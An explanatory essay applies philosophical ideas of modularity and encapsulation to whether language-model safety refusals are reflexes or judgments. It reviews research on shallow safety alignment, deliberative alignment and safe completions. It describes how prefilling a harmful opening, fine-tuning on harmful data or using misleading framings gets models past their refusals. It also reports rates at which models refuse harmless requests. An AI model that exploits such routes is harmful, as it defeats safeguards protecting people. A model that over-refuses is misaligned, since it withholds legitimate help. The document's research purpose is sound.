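# Are safety refusals in language models reflexes or judgments?

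## What it means for a refusal to be encapsulated

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any task a user can describe, but their developers train them to refuse some requests for reasons of safety or policy. Developers rely on these refusals as a safeguard against misuse. Researchers disagree about what sort of process produces them.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model replies that it cannot help with producing toxic substances. The words "poisonous gas" may have triggered the refusal, because training has linked such phrases to an apology regardless of what else the request contains. Or the model may have represented the request as a possible step towards hurting someone, weighed that against the more ordinary reasons for asking, and chosen caution. The reply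 fits both explanations, but adding context can help distinguish them. If the user adds that she trains hotel cleaning staff and wants a warning notice for the supply cupboard, the model should stop refusing if it was making a judgment, but not if the phrase triggered the refusal.

Philosophers of psychology call a process informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the system. For refusals, a reflex is a fast, mandatory and encapsulated response to a trigger, while a judgment is a response that relevant context can change.

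### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue many kinds of text but has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Next, people, or another model following written guidelines, compare candidate answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The preferences favour refusing dangerous requests and helping with ordinary ones, but no stage of training specifies how the model should distinguish the two. A crude association between alarming words and apologies would fit many of the examples, as would a general ability to recognise harm, so training could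 produce either or a mixture of both.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and turns every token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one after another. The list that represents a token at a given layer is its activation. Within the layers, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of a question can hold a good deal of information about the whole question. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to an activation or subtract from it. Some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text or of the model's behaviour. For example, adding a refusal direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model refuse less.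 The model writes its answer one token at a time and takes each new token as input before it produces the next. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer.

### Fodor's marks of a module

The idea of encapsulation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, who argued that parts of the mind, chiefly perception and language, work as modules: specialised systems that run without consulting most of what a person knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets them out, the marks of a module are nine:

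1. domain specificity (the system handles a narrow range of subject matter)
2. mandatory operation
3. limited central accessibility (introspection cannot reach its intermediate steps)
4. fast processing
5. informational encapsulation
6. "shallow" outputs
7. fixed neural architecture
8. characteristic patterns of breakdown
9. a characteristic course of development

A system can be modular without having all of these features, since Fodor requires only that it be modular "to some interesting extent". Encapsulation matters more than the other features, partly because it helps explain several of them.

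Learning to refuse does not rule out encapsulation, even though Fodor had innate systems in mind. The philosopher Zoe Jenkin (2025) points out in *Encapsulated Failures* that a mind can acquire its internal divisions through experience, and that a system can be encapsulated without having the other marks of a module.

*Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) illustrates encapsulation with the eyeblink. Even if you are certain that a friend would never poke you in the eye, you blink when he jabs a finger close enough and fast enough. Your knowledge of his character doesn't affect the blink. A chess move, by contrast, depends on whether the player wants to win, what she believes about the position, and what she thinks her opponent believes about her.

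At least some visual processing is like the blink in that the viewer's beliefs and desires don't affect it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them with a ruler, and wanting the illusion to stop has no effect either.

Fodor also concluded from this that a system can make inferences without drawing on everything the organism knows, which may be the lesson that matters most for language models. A reflex is "dumb" in two separate ways. The stimulus leads to the response without any inference, and the response ignores the organism's beliefs and desires. Vision needs a great deal of inference to work out the layout of a scene from patterns of light, but that inference still leaves out what the viewer learned from the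 ruler. Its premises can come from a private store. Fodor compares a module to a special-purpose computer that can consult only its own database and the current stimulus. He criticized earlier psychologists for supposing that, because perception involves inference and inference needs premises, everything a person knows must be available to perception.

A refusal could work like that. A model might recognise a dangerous request in a dozen languages and through heavy paraphrase. This would show that a lot of computation lies behind the refusal, but not that the computation can draw on the rest of what the model represents. Even a sophisticated detector is encapsulated, in Fodor's sense, if it ignores everything else the model represents.

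Four of the other marks carry over to refusals with some adjustment. One is mandatory operation, which means that the right stimulus starts a process that runs to completion whatever the system's goals. For example, a native English speaker cannot hear an English sentence as mere noise, however hard she tries. A mandatory refusal would start whenever its trigger appeared and run to completion, even when the developer's instructions and the user's evident purpose both favoured helping.

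Speed is harder to apply to language models. Fodor counted a mental process as fast if it took half a second or less, but clock time is of little use here because a model ordinarily puts every token through the same layers. A closer equivalent is how much text the model writes before the outcome is fixed. A refusal is fast in this sense if the opening words of the answer already determine it. On one view, known as shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly changes those first few tokens.

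Fodor used "shallow" differently, to describe outputs that take little computation and carry little specific information. For example, the visual system might deliver the category DOG or CHAIR, but not PROTON. A stock apology is shallow in his sense, but a refusal that names the particular danger and then helps with the harmless part of the request is not.

Selective breakdown is the mark of a module that experimenters can test most directly. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. If researchers could disable refusal and leave a model otherwise competent, refusal would be separable in the same way. But separability is a weaker property than encapsulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers, a later defender of modules, still holds that they can break down separately but drops the requirement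 that they take in no outside information. A refusal mechanism could likewise draw on information from throughout the model and still be removable without damaging the rest.

### Penetrability, and matters of degree

Zenon Pylyshyn's *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999) uses a related concept, cognitive penetrability. A system is cognitively penetrable if a person's wants or beliefs can change how it works in a way that fits the content of those wants or beliefs. This definition suggests testing a system by telling or showing people something new and seeing whether their behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given what they have learned. Solving a crossword and working out what caused a noise outside the window both pass easily. Pylyshyn claims that early vision, the part of seeing that recovers the three-dimensional shape of surfaces, does not pass.

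Pylyshyn requires that the change make sense, which rules out influences that alter an output without any logical connection to the content of a belief, such as a shift of attention that merely strengthens some signals and weakens others. The same requirement should apply to refusals. If a string of meaningless characters makes a refusal disappear, the context has changed the outcome without giving the model any fact that would justify the change. This is not evidence of judgment and, if anything, is evidence against it.

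On the usual account, which some philosophers dispute, encapsulation entails impenetrability but not the reverse. A fully encapsulated system takes in no outside information while it works, whereas an impenetrable one is closed to beliefs and goals but may still take information from other specialised systems. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a mouth form "ga" while a recording plays "ba" report hearing "da". Their hearing draws on sight, but it may still be closed to what they believe. A model's refusal could likewise take in a signal about harm from another part of the network and still be closed to the developer's instructions.

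Both properties come in degrees. According to Jenkin, the degree of encapsulation depends on which information a system can reach, from which parts of the mind, how often, how quickly, in what range of contexts, and using how many resources. Visual edge detection uses hardly anything besides contrast, so it is more encapsulated than the language faculty, which regularly uses sight and hearing but not smell. Carruthers distinguishes systems that can use no outside information from systems that cannot use all of it. Almost any refusal mechanism would count as encapsulated in the second, weaker sense, which is a reason not to rely much on that sense.

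A system can be encapsulated even if experience shapes it over time. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. Researchers usually take this to mean that childhood surroundings shape the visual system, although knowledge acquired a moment ago does not. The contrast is sharper in language models, whose weights change during training but not while they answer. Nobody doubts that training changes refusals, and the dispute over encapsulation is about how refusals respond to context at the moment of answering. Developers could retrain an over-cautious model until it helped with the notice for the supply cupboard, and the new pattern of refusals might be just as closed to context as the old one.

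### Fear of flying

Emotions are closer to evaluations of danger than blinks and illusions are. Some people believe that flying is safe but are still afraid when the plane takes off. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite being in tension with the person's own judgment. An essay on the philosophy site iCog emphasizes the persistence. A fear that fades as soon as the passenger notices the conflict hardly counts as recalcitrant. A clearer example is a passenger who keeps repeating that the plane is safe and stays afraid.

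The philosopher Paul Griffiths (1990), in *Modularity, and the psychoevolutionary theory of emotion*, attributes such fear to a modular appraisal system. The system classes a stimulus as dangerous and sets off an evolved bodily response, and its classification can conflict with the person's reasoned conclusion. The passenger trembles because the system has registered danger, even though she sincerely denies that there is any. In Griffiths's account, the response is innate but its triggers are largely learnt, which makes fear a better model for a trained refusal than the eyeblink.

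Griffiths also allows that ordinary thinking can start the same response, and how it starts seems to matter. In an experiment discussed in the iCog essay, McRae and colleagues (2012) compared emotions caused by the perceptible features of a stimulus with emotions caused by people's interpretation of events. Reappraisal, or thinking about the situation differently, was better at calming the emotions that came from interpretation. Refusals may also start in either way. The same apology could come from a trigger on one occasion and from an assessment on another. If so, there would be no single answer to whether refusals are reflexes or judgments, and results from one kind of request would not automatically apply to others.

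Kate Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, holds that recalcitrant emotions need not come from a separate kind of mechanism. Emotions usually change when beliefs do, she argues, and we notice the recalcitrant ones because they are exceptions. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people also hold on to beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was false, and few would conclude from this that belief is a reflex.

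Pendoley's reply raises the standard of evidence for calling refusals encapsulated. A single refusal that persists after a good explanation proves little. The evidence would have to be a pattern across many requests, preferably compared with how readily the same model revises its other conclusions. She adds in a note that it may be rational to avoid a sufficiently bad outcome even if one thinks it unlikely, provided that little is lost by avoiding it. A model that refuses a request it rates as probably innocent may likewise be applying a cautious threshold, which is a judgment, though perhaps a poor one.

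### Why the concept fits a transformer awkwardly

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the stimulus is clearly separate from background knowledge, since the lines are on the page and their measured lengths are in the viewer's memory. A language model's prompt mixes the two. It contains the request, the user's explanation of it and often instructions from the developer, and attention can carry information from all of them to the point where the answer begins.

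An encapsulated system may use anything in its input, so a response can vary with the input and still be a reflex. A blink depends on how fast the finger moves, and nobody takes that as a sign of deliberation. Similarly, a refusal that disappears when the user mentions hotel staff could still be encapsulated, if the mention is simply part of a more complicated trigger. But if everything a process draws on counts as input, then every process is encapsulated by definition, a reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly guards against. Anyone who asks whether refusal is encapsulated therefore has to decide beforehand what the trigger is and what counts as information outside it. A reasonable choice is to treat the wording and topic of the request as the trigger. The information outside it is then the surrounding facts, the model's own assessment of harm, and any conclusion it reaches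 in writing before it answers.

Refusal could be encapsulated in a transformer even though the same weights serve every task and later layers can in principle use whatever earlier layers have left in the activations. Most regions of the human cortex also serve several tasks, and the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, who has emphasized that finding, holds that a function can be encapsulated without having a region to itself. A system can also have access to an entire database and consult only a small part of it. For a transformer, then, encapsulation has to mean that some body of information doesn't affect refusal even though it is present in the network and shapes other outputs. Fodor reserved the term for limits that are relatively rigid and permanent, so an occasional failure to use the information would not qualify. Experiments are needed to find out whether refusal has such limits,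 and their design depends on which information is in question.

### Insensitive to what?

The word "encapsulated" often covers three different questions, and the answers could differ for the same model. For example, a model might refuse less often when users explain their reasons but still refuse requests that it describes as harmless when asked.

To test whether refusal is insensitive to facts in the prompt, experimenters keep the request the same word for word and vary a surrounding fact that bears on whether helping would do harm. If refusal is a judgment, refusals should become rarer when the fact makes harm less likely and more common when it makes harm more likely. An irrelevant addition of the same length and tone serves as a control, since any extra text might shift the result. Experimenters can also keep the facts constant and change only the wording. Replacing "poisonous gas" with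 a milder phrase of the same meaning should change refusals a great deal if they are reflexes and very little if they are judgments. Sensitivity to facts in the prompt is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a reflex can have a complicated trigger. Insensitivity doesn't necessarily indicate a reflex either, since users sometimes lie and a model may have taken an unsupported claim into account and discounted it.

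A refusal is encapsulated in one sense if it is insensitive to the model's own assessment of harm. This sense is the closest to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer to someone who has measured both and found them equal. Testing for it requires measuring the model's assessment separately from its refusal. Researchers can ask the model in a fresh conversation how harmful it would be to answer, or estimate from its activations how harmful it represents the request to be. They then look for requests on which the assessment and the refusal disagree. A correlation between the two would not show that refusal depends on the assessment, because the same alarming words could cause both. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the internal representation of harm while keeping the text the same, then checking whether refusal changes. Disagreements can also mislead.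 What a model writes about a request in one conversation may differ from what it represented when it refused in another, and a model with a cautious threshold may refuse a request that it consistently assesses as only slightly harmful.

*Is refusal insensitive to explicit reasoning?* Only models that write out their reasoning allow a direct test. Experimenters can count the cases in which the chain of thought favours helping but the model refuses anyway. Cases in which the reasoning and the answer agree are harder to interpret, because the reasoning may only justify an outcome that was already fixed. A stronger test is to rewrite the reasoning so that it reaches the opposite conclusion, leave the request unchanged, and see whether the answer changes. A changed answer must still meet Pylyshyn's condition, because the model takes its chain of thought as input text. If any confident sentence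 inserted there can prevent the refusal, whether or not it gives a reason, then the sentence is acting as one more trigger.

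## The case that refusal is a trained reflex

A trained reflex would act quickly and be simple enough to instill with little training. Refusals in many language models fit that description. Safety training changes the first few words of an answer far more than anything after them, and much of what reads like a considered refusal is ordinary text prediction continuing from a stock opening. There is also a philosophical argument that the usual training is unlikely to produce anything but competing habits, because it never teaches a model to weigh one norm against another.

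### The stock opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and measured it in two small models of the time, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Developers had released each model as a base version, with pre-training only, and a chat version, so comparing them isolates what the later training added. The researchers used 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful.

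The trained Llama model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. This uniformity across 11 kinds of misuse fits Fodor's description of shallow outputs.

To find out how much of the models' safety came from these openings, the researchers tested the base models, which had never learned to refuse. They started each answer with one of five refusal phrases and let the base model continue. The table gives the share of instructions that led to a harmful answer.

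| Model | Trained version | Base version | Base version, answer started with a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.1% | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |

The phrase "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best in both models. With it, a base model with no safety training was about as safe on this test as the trained one. This is probably because people who write those words seldom go on to give the instructions, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety by changing only the probability of a few opening words.

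In the reverse experiment, the researchers started the trained models' answers with the first words of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful results climbed quickly from near zero to more than 50%. The request was the same and still plainly harmful. If the models had refused because they represented it as harmful, one might expect the same representation to stop the answer a few words later, but often it didn't.

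### Where training changed the model

Behaviour alone does not reveal which of a model's predictions the training altered. For that, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models token by token, using a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the trained model's probability for each possible next token and Q is the base model's, then

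D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every token x that could come next. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

An invented example with only two possible outcomes gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that at the first token of an answer to a harmful request, the trained model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05. The divergence is

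0.95 ln (0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln (0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats.

Now take a later token, with an answer already under way, and let the two outcomes be that the text continues as it began or that it changes course. If the trained model gives continuation 0.92 and the base model gives it 0.90, the divergence is

0.92 ln (0.92/0.90) + 0.08 ln (0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.002 nats.

The first figure is more than a thousand times the second. In this example, training greatly changed the start of the answer but almost nothing after it.

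The real measurements had roughly this pattern, though with a less extreme contrast. Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer, then computed the divergence between the base and trained versions of a model at each position in the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A few words into a harmful answer, the trained model predicted the next word much as the base model did. Because the answers were harmful, the comparison captures what training contributes where a refusal would still be useful.

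Further training also seems to remove refusal at the first few tokens. Training on harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and the predictions for the first tokens changed the most. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and left later ones much freer to change, the rate reached only 4.6%. Protecting the opening tokens was enough to preserve nearly all of the refusals, which is better evidence than the divergence curve because it comes from an intervention.

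### Why training rewards the shortcut

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For a harmful answer h, this means

P(h) = P(first token of h) × P(rest of h | first token of h).

Training can reduce the probability of a complete harmful answer to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token to zero. A method that scores complete answers then has nothing left to correct, even if the model would be certain to produce the rest of the harmful text once it got past that token.

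Neither of the usual training stages teaches a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues explain. People write the examples for fine-tuning, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would have followed. The preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies mostly in the early tokens.

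Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace a further cause to the base model's existing predictions. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the score of the correct token is one minus the probability the model gives it. With the invented figures from above, if the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.90, the push is 0.95 on the first word and only 0.10 on the later one. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict once the first ones are in place, so training on them changes the model little.

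The measurements that support this explanation come from the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around one half, whether the text was a refusal or a harmful answer. That is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings are possible, but much lower than the near-certainty that the accompanying proof assumes. The proof therefore describes an idealised version of what happens in these models.

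A more general proof comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Suppose that every finished answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, and let hₜ be the score one should expect after seeing the first t tokens. As the model writes, hₜ moves up or down until the outcome is settled. Training tries to lower the expected harm while paying a cost for KL divergence from the base model. Young shows that the token at position t contributes to the first part of this training signal only through the quantity

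E [ Cov ( hₜ , ∇ log P(token t | tokens before it) ) ].

The second term inside the covariance is the change in the weights that would make a given token more likely. The covariance is large if some choices of token lead to much more harm than others, and zero if they all leave the expected harm the same. Every position past the harm horizon, the paper's term for the point at which the harm is settled, contributes exactly zero. If that point comes early, shallow alignment is the best solution to the problem developers have set, and more data or longer training will not deepen it.

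The theorem does not show that harm is settled early, only what follows if it is. Lyu and colleagues give a reason to think it often is, since a base model tends to continue whatever it has begun. Young also points out that all positions in a transformer share the same weights, so training aimed at the first tokens will shift later predictions as a side effect. Under the theorem's assumptions, these side effects are uncorrelated with harm, so a modest divergence late in an answer is poor evidence of deeper training.

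This work helps the reflex view by removing a reason to expect anything more sophisticated. Developers wanted models that decline harmful requests, and changing the opening of the answer satisfies the training objective almost completely, without requiring a grasp of harm that stays active throughout.

### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

Researchers have found much the same thing in models newer than Llama-2 and Gemma-7B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the token-by-token comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer, falling to about 0.5 later. Most of the tokens that the base model still favoured over the trained one were punctuation, formatting and other structural elements. KL divergence picks up any difference in prediction, including style, so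 neither figure measures safety alone.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a wider range of models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% once a harmful answer was under way. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, stayed high for longer but eventually dropped below 25%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that, across 32 recent open models, supplying a ready-made opening for the model's answer more than tripled the rate of harmful answers on average.

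Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, but researchers can often predict whether they will refuse before any visible reasoning begins. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to predict the final outcome from the activation at the first token, in models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families. It was right about 88% of the time, after correcting for how common each outcome was. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 would be guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, and about 74% of the passages that looked like deliberation came when the outcome was already fixed.

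The pattern has persisted well beyond the models in which researchers first described it, but it is not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as normal in current models, but its training method moves most of the divergence into a written assessment that precedes the decision. The reasoning-based method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) keeps the divergence high across the whole answer. It is harder to tell how far this applies to the strongest commercial models, because the token-by-token comparison needs both the trained model and its base version, which the companies do not release, and because newer models have long since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.

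### Dispositions without deliberation

Even a model that decides late in its answer whether to refuse could be responding only to trigger words. Millière's argument in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) would apply to such a model too, because it concerns what training teaches a model to respond to.

The argument begins with conflicts between norms. Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model sometimes cannot follow all of these norms at once. A mild example is a question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas. Answering is helpful, but it violates the norm of harmlessness if the user means to hurt someone, so the model risks breaking a norm whether it answers or refuses.

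People face such conflicts constantly and can often resolve them by reasoning. Millière draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who distinguished a *prima facie* duty, which carries some weight, from what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who has promised to meet a friend but could prevent a serious accident on the way has a *prima facie* duty to do each, and weighing the two shows that they should break the promise. Psychologists who favour dual-process theories describe a corresponding division between fast, intuitive responses and slower reflection, through which a person can notice that an intuition conflicts with a principle and override the intuition.

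People don't always reflect. When a fraudster phones an employee and pleads for urgent access to a company's files, the employee's duty to help a colleague conflicts with the duty to protect information, and this tactic works better on people who are stressed or overloaded. But an employee with a moment to think can ask what would happen if she refused, or whether the caller could get help more safely.

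According to Millière, preference training gives a model nothing equivalent. It rewards particular kinds of answer to particular kinds of prompt, which strengthens dispositions to help and to refuse. It does not add a process for detecting when the two conflict and determining which matters more in the case at hand. When a prompt activates both, the model acts on the stronger one, and the prompt's wording and framing determine which is stronger. A model that has learned to refuse a request about building a bomb will probably refuse one about building a missile, but an unfamiliar framing may lead it to help. Developers can then train the model against that framing, but users will find another. Millière applies the same diagnosis to reasoning models.

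This gives "shallow" a second meaning, that training reinforces links between inputs and outputs that generalise only to similar inputs. Millière considers this more important than the first meaning, which comes from the token measurements. He cites those measurements as evidence that training leaves harmful capacities in place and makes them harder to reach.

Millière argues that models can often see through an implausible story, contrary to the objection that they simply fail to. If asked whether such a story is plausible, a model will readily call it odd, and some effective framings are plausible anyway. If that is right, the model has information that bears on whether to refuse, and the refusal doesn't use it. This is very close to the Müller-Lyer illusion and is probably the argument's best support for encapsulation, although it rests on a general observation about what models can do,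 not on a count of how often refusals fail to use what the model can recognize.

A training experiment offers a more direct check on whether refusals follow wording. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from the base versions of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each in three ways. One method had the model imitate good answers, another used preferences between answers, and the third was imitation again but with written reasoning placed before each safety decision. They then tried 250 harmless requests designed to look dangerous. A response to alarming words should misfire on these, and it did:

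| Model | Base | Imitation | Preferences | Imitation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 31.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 32.0% | 24.0% |

Each figure is the share of harmless requests that the model refused. Models given preference training refused about a third of them, as Millière would predict. But adding reasons to the imitation data (last column) lowered the rate in every model and almost eliminated these refusals in Gemma, which makes a general claim about refusal harder to support. It also made the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests grow gradually from layer to layer in Llama and Qwen, whereas with the other two methods the signal peaked in the middle layers. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some unusually worded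 ones. Even so, how much a refusal behaves like a trigger seems to depend on how developers trained the model.

The argument from framing has a deeper problem. A story can stop a model from refusing a dangerous request, so context must affect refusal somehow. Millière can answer that the context only strengthens a competing disposition to help. But if the strengths of the two dispositions vary with relevant circumstances, the process begins to look like weighing. Pylyshyn's condition, that a change must make sense given the content of what was added, is the right test here, but the usual cases don't show whether it is met. A misleading framing typically combines emotional or social pressure with false claims that would justify helping if they were true. A model that then helps has made a judgment, on bad evidence, only if it accepted the claims rather than responding to the pressure.

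Repeated failures also don't prove that a capacity is missing. People fall for fraud, and Millière takes this to mean that their ability to deliberate sometimes fails to engage. A defender of the judgment view could explain a model's lapses in the same way. Millière is probably right that people are harder to fool with these particular framings, but that is a difference in reliability, and showing a difference in kind would take further argument.

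### What an early decision leaves open

Llama-2-7B processes the entire prompt through all 32 of its layers before it produces the first word of its answer. A refusal settled by the opening words can therefore still depend on the whole prompt, just as a judge who announces her verdict before giving her reasons may have considered all the evidence.

Two imaginary models illustrate the problem. One has learned to apologise whenever a request contains the phrase "poisonous gas". The other considers who is asking, why, and how much damage an answer could do, and refuses if the balance is bad. Both might assign a probability of 0.95 to an opening apology when someone who wants to poison a neighbour makes a bare request, and both might continue a harmful answer if someone else had started it. Their divergence curves could be identical. The models would respond differently to a hotel supervisor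 who needs a warning notice about poisonous gas for the supply cupboard, but an experiment that varies only the answer cannot reveal that difference.

Almost all the research on shallow alignment keeps the request fixed. Qi and colleagues left the harmful instructions unchanged and varied how the answers began. Young's proof also holds the prompt fixed, so it cannot show how refusal varies with context. The classifier in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* uses an activation that may already reflect everything in the prompt, so it would be expected to succeed if the model had weighed the request while reading it. Its success is evidence against the narrower claim that the written reasoning makes the decision.

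Early commitment therefore shows that refusal is fast, which is one of Fodor's marks, but leaves open whether it is encapsulated.

The timing of refusals supports the reflex view in one respect. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and read the model's activations there. From these, a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, and it kept working thousands of tokens into an answer. Inserting the marker also brought refusals back, raising the refusal rate to over 95% in Claude Sonnet 4. Without it, the same models had mostly continued the harmful text. They could recognise the harm and refuse, but ordinarily did so only at the point in a conversation where training had taught them to.

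That looks like a rigid limit on when a model refuses. It is less clear whether the model had already made an assessment and failed to act on it, because the classifier did considerably worse on the activation at the last word of the answer. The model may not combine the relevant information until the marker prompts it to, in which case it had no finished assessment of the ongoing answer to act on. When the marker does appear, the refusal that follows takes account of all the preceding text, including the harmful text the model has just produced.

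## The case that refusal is a judgment open to context

A model that commits to refusing within its first few words may still have taken the whole prompt into account. On the judgment view, it has represented what the user wants and what an answer could lead to, and it would have helped if those had been different. This need not be true of every refusal by every model. Most of the evidence for trained reflexes comes from models that were trained to imitate refusals or trained on preferences between finished answers, and developers have since changed what they train for. The claim worth testing is that a model's refusals will come to depend on reasons if training gives it those reasons and rewards it for using them.

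### Teaching the policy along with the refusal

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. The method trains a model to recall a written safety policy in its chain of thought and work out how the policy applies before it answers. Earlier methods showed a model which requests to refuse, and the model may or may not have inferred the principle behind the refusals.

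*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train a model to reason about safety policies. Each training request belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a policy that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The developers attach the policy to the request, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the chain of thought and the answer. Another model with access to the policy discards examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining requests and train the model on them, along with the recorded reasoning and answers. The model can reproduce that reasoning only if it has learned the policy's content. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces its own reasoning and answers, and a judge model with access to the policy scores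 the results.

Millière, whose argument for shallow dispositions appears in the case for reflexes, calls this a promising development. He notes that in OpenAI's first results, o1 let through less harmful content and also wrongly refused fewer legitimate requests. A trigger that fires more readily blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones, so reducing both errors requires telling the two apart more accurately. A model that applies a policy to each case should be better at this, although a better-trained detector would be too.

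A model that reasons over a policy can respond to context only as far as the policy allows. If the policy were never to answer questions about virology, a model that reasoned perfectly would refuse both a vaccine researcher and a bored teenager. Similarly, a pharmacist may fully understand a genuine patient's situation and still have to refuse because the patient has no prescription. So when a model trained to reason over a policy ignores a relevant fact, the cause may be the policy's content rather than a limit on what the model's refusals can take into account.

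### From the request to the answer

As OpenAI first used it, deliberative alignment still ended in a choice between complying and refusing, and that choice could depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two messages asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering specification but refused the one that began as a plain request to be told how to do it.

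In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first message as a calculation about pyrotechnics. It treated the second as a request for instructions on an explosive or incendiary device, found that its policy disallowed such instructions, and refused. Each conclusion was sensible given how o3 had described the request, but both messages involved the same information, and the wording seems to have determined which description o3 used. A model can apply a policy competently and still depend on surface features when it first classifies a request.

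Yuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to o3 paying too much attention to the intent implied by the prompt. A defender of the judgment view could add that people also reasonably infer intent from wording. But the second wording in this pair is at most slightly more suspicious than the first, so the change from full help to none is hard to justify. This is also a single pair chosen to illustrate a problem, so we can't tell from it how often o3 behaved this way.

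OpenAI responded by training models for safe completions, an approach it built into GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illicit to whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. A model may therefore describe the common tactics of car thieves in broad terms but not coach someone through a theft.

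In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Invented scores can illustrate the effect. A fully detailed answer to a risky question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A stock apology is safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. A general answer with sound safety advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.60. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model is declining, so even a refusal earns more if it fits the request.

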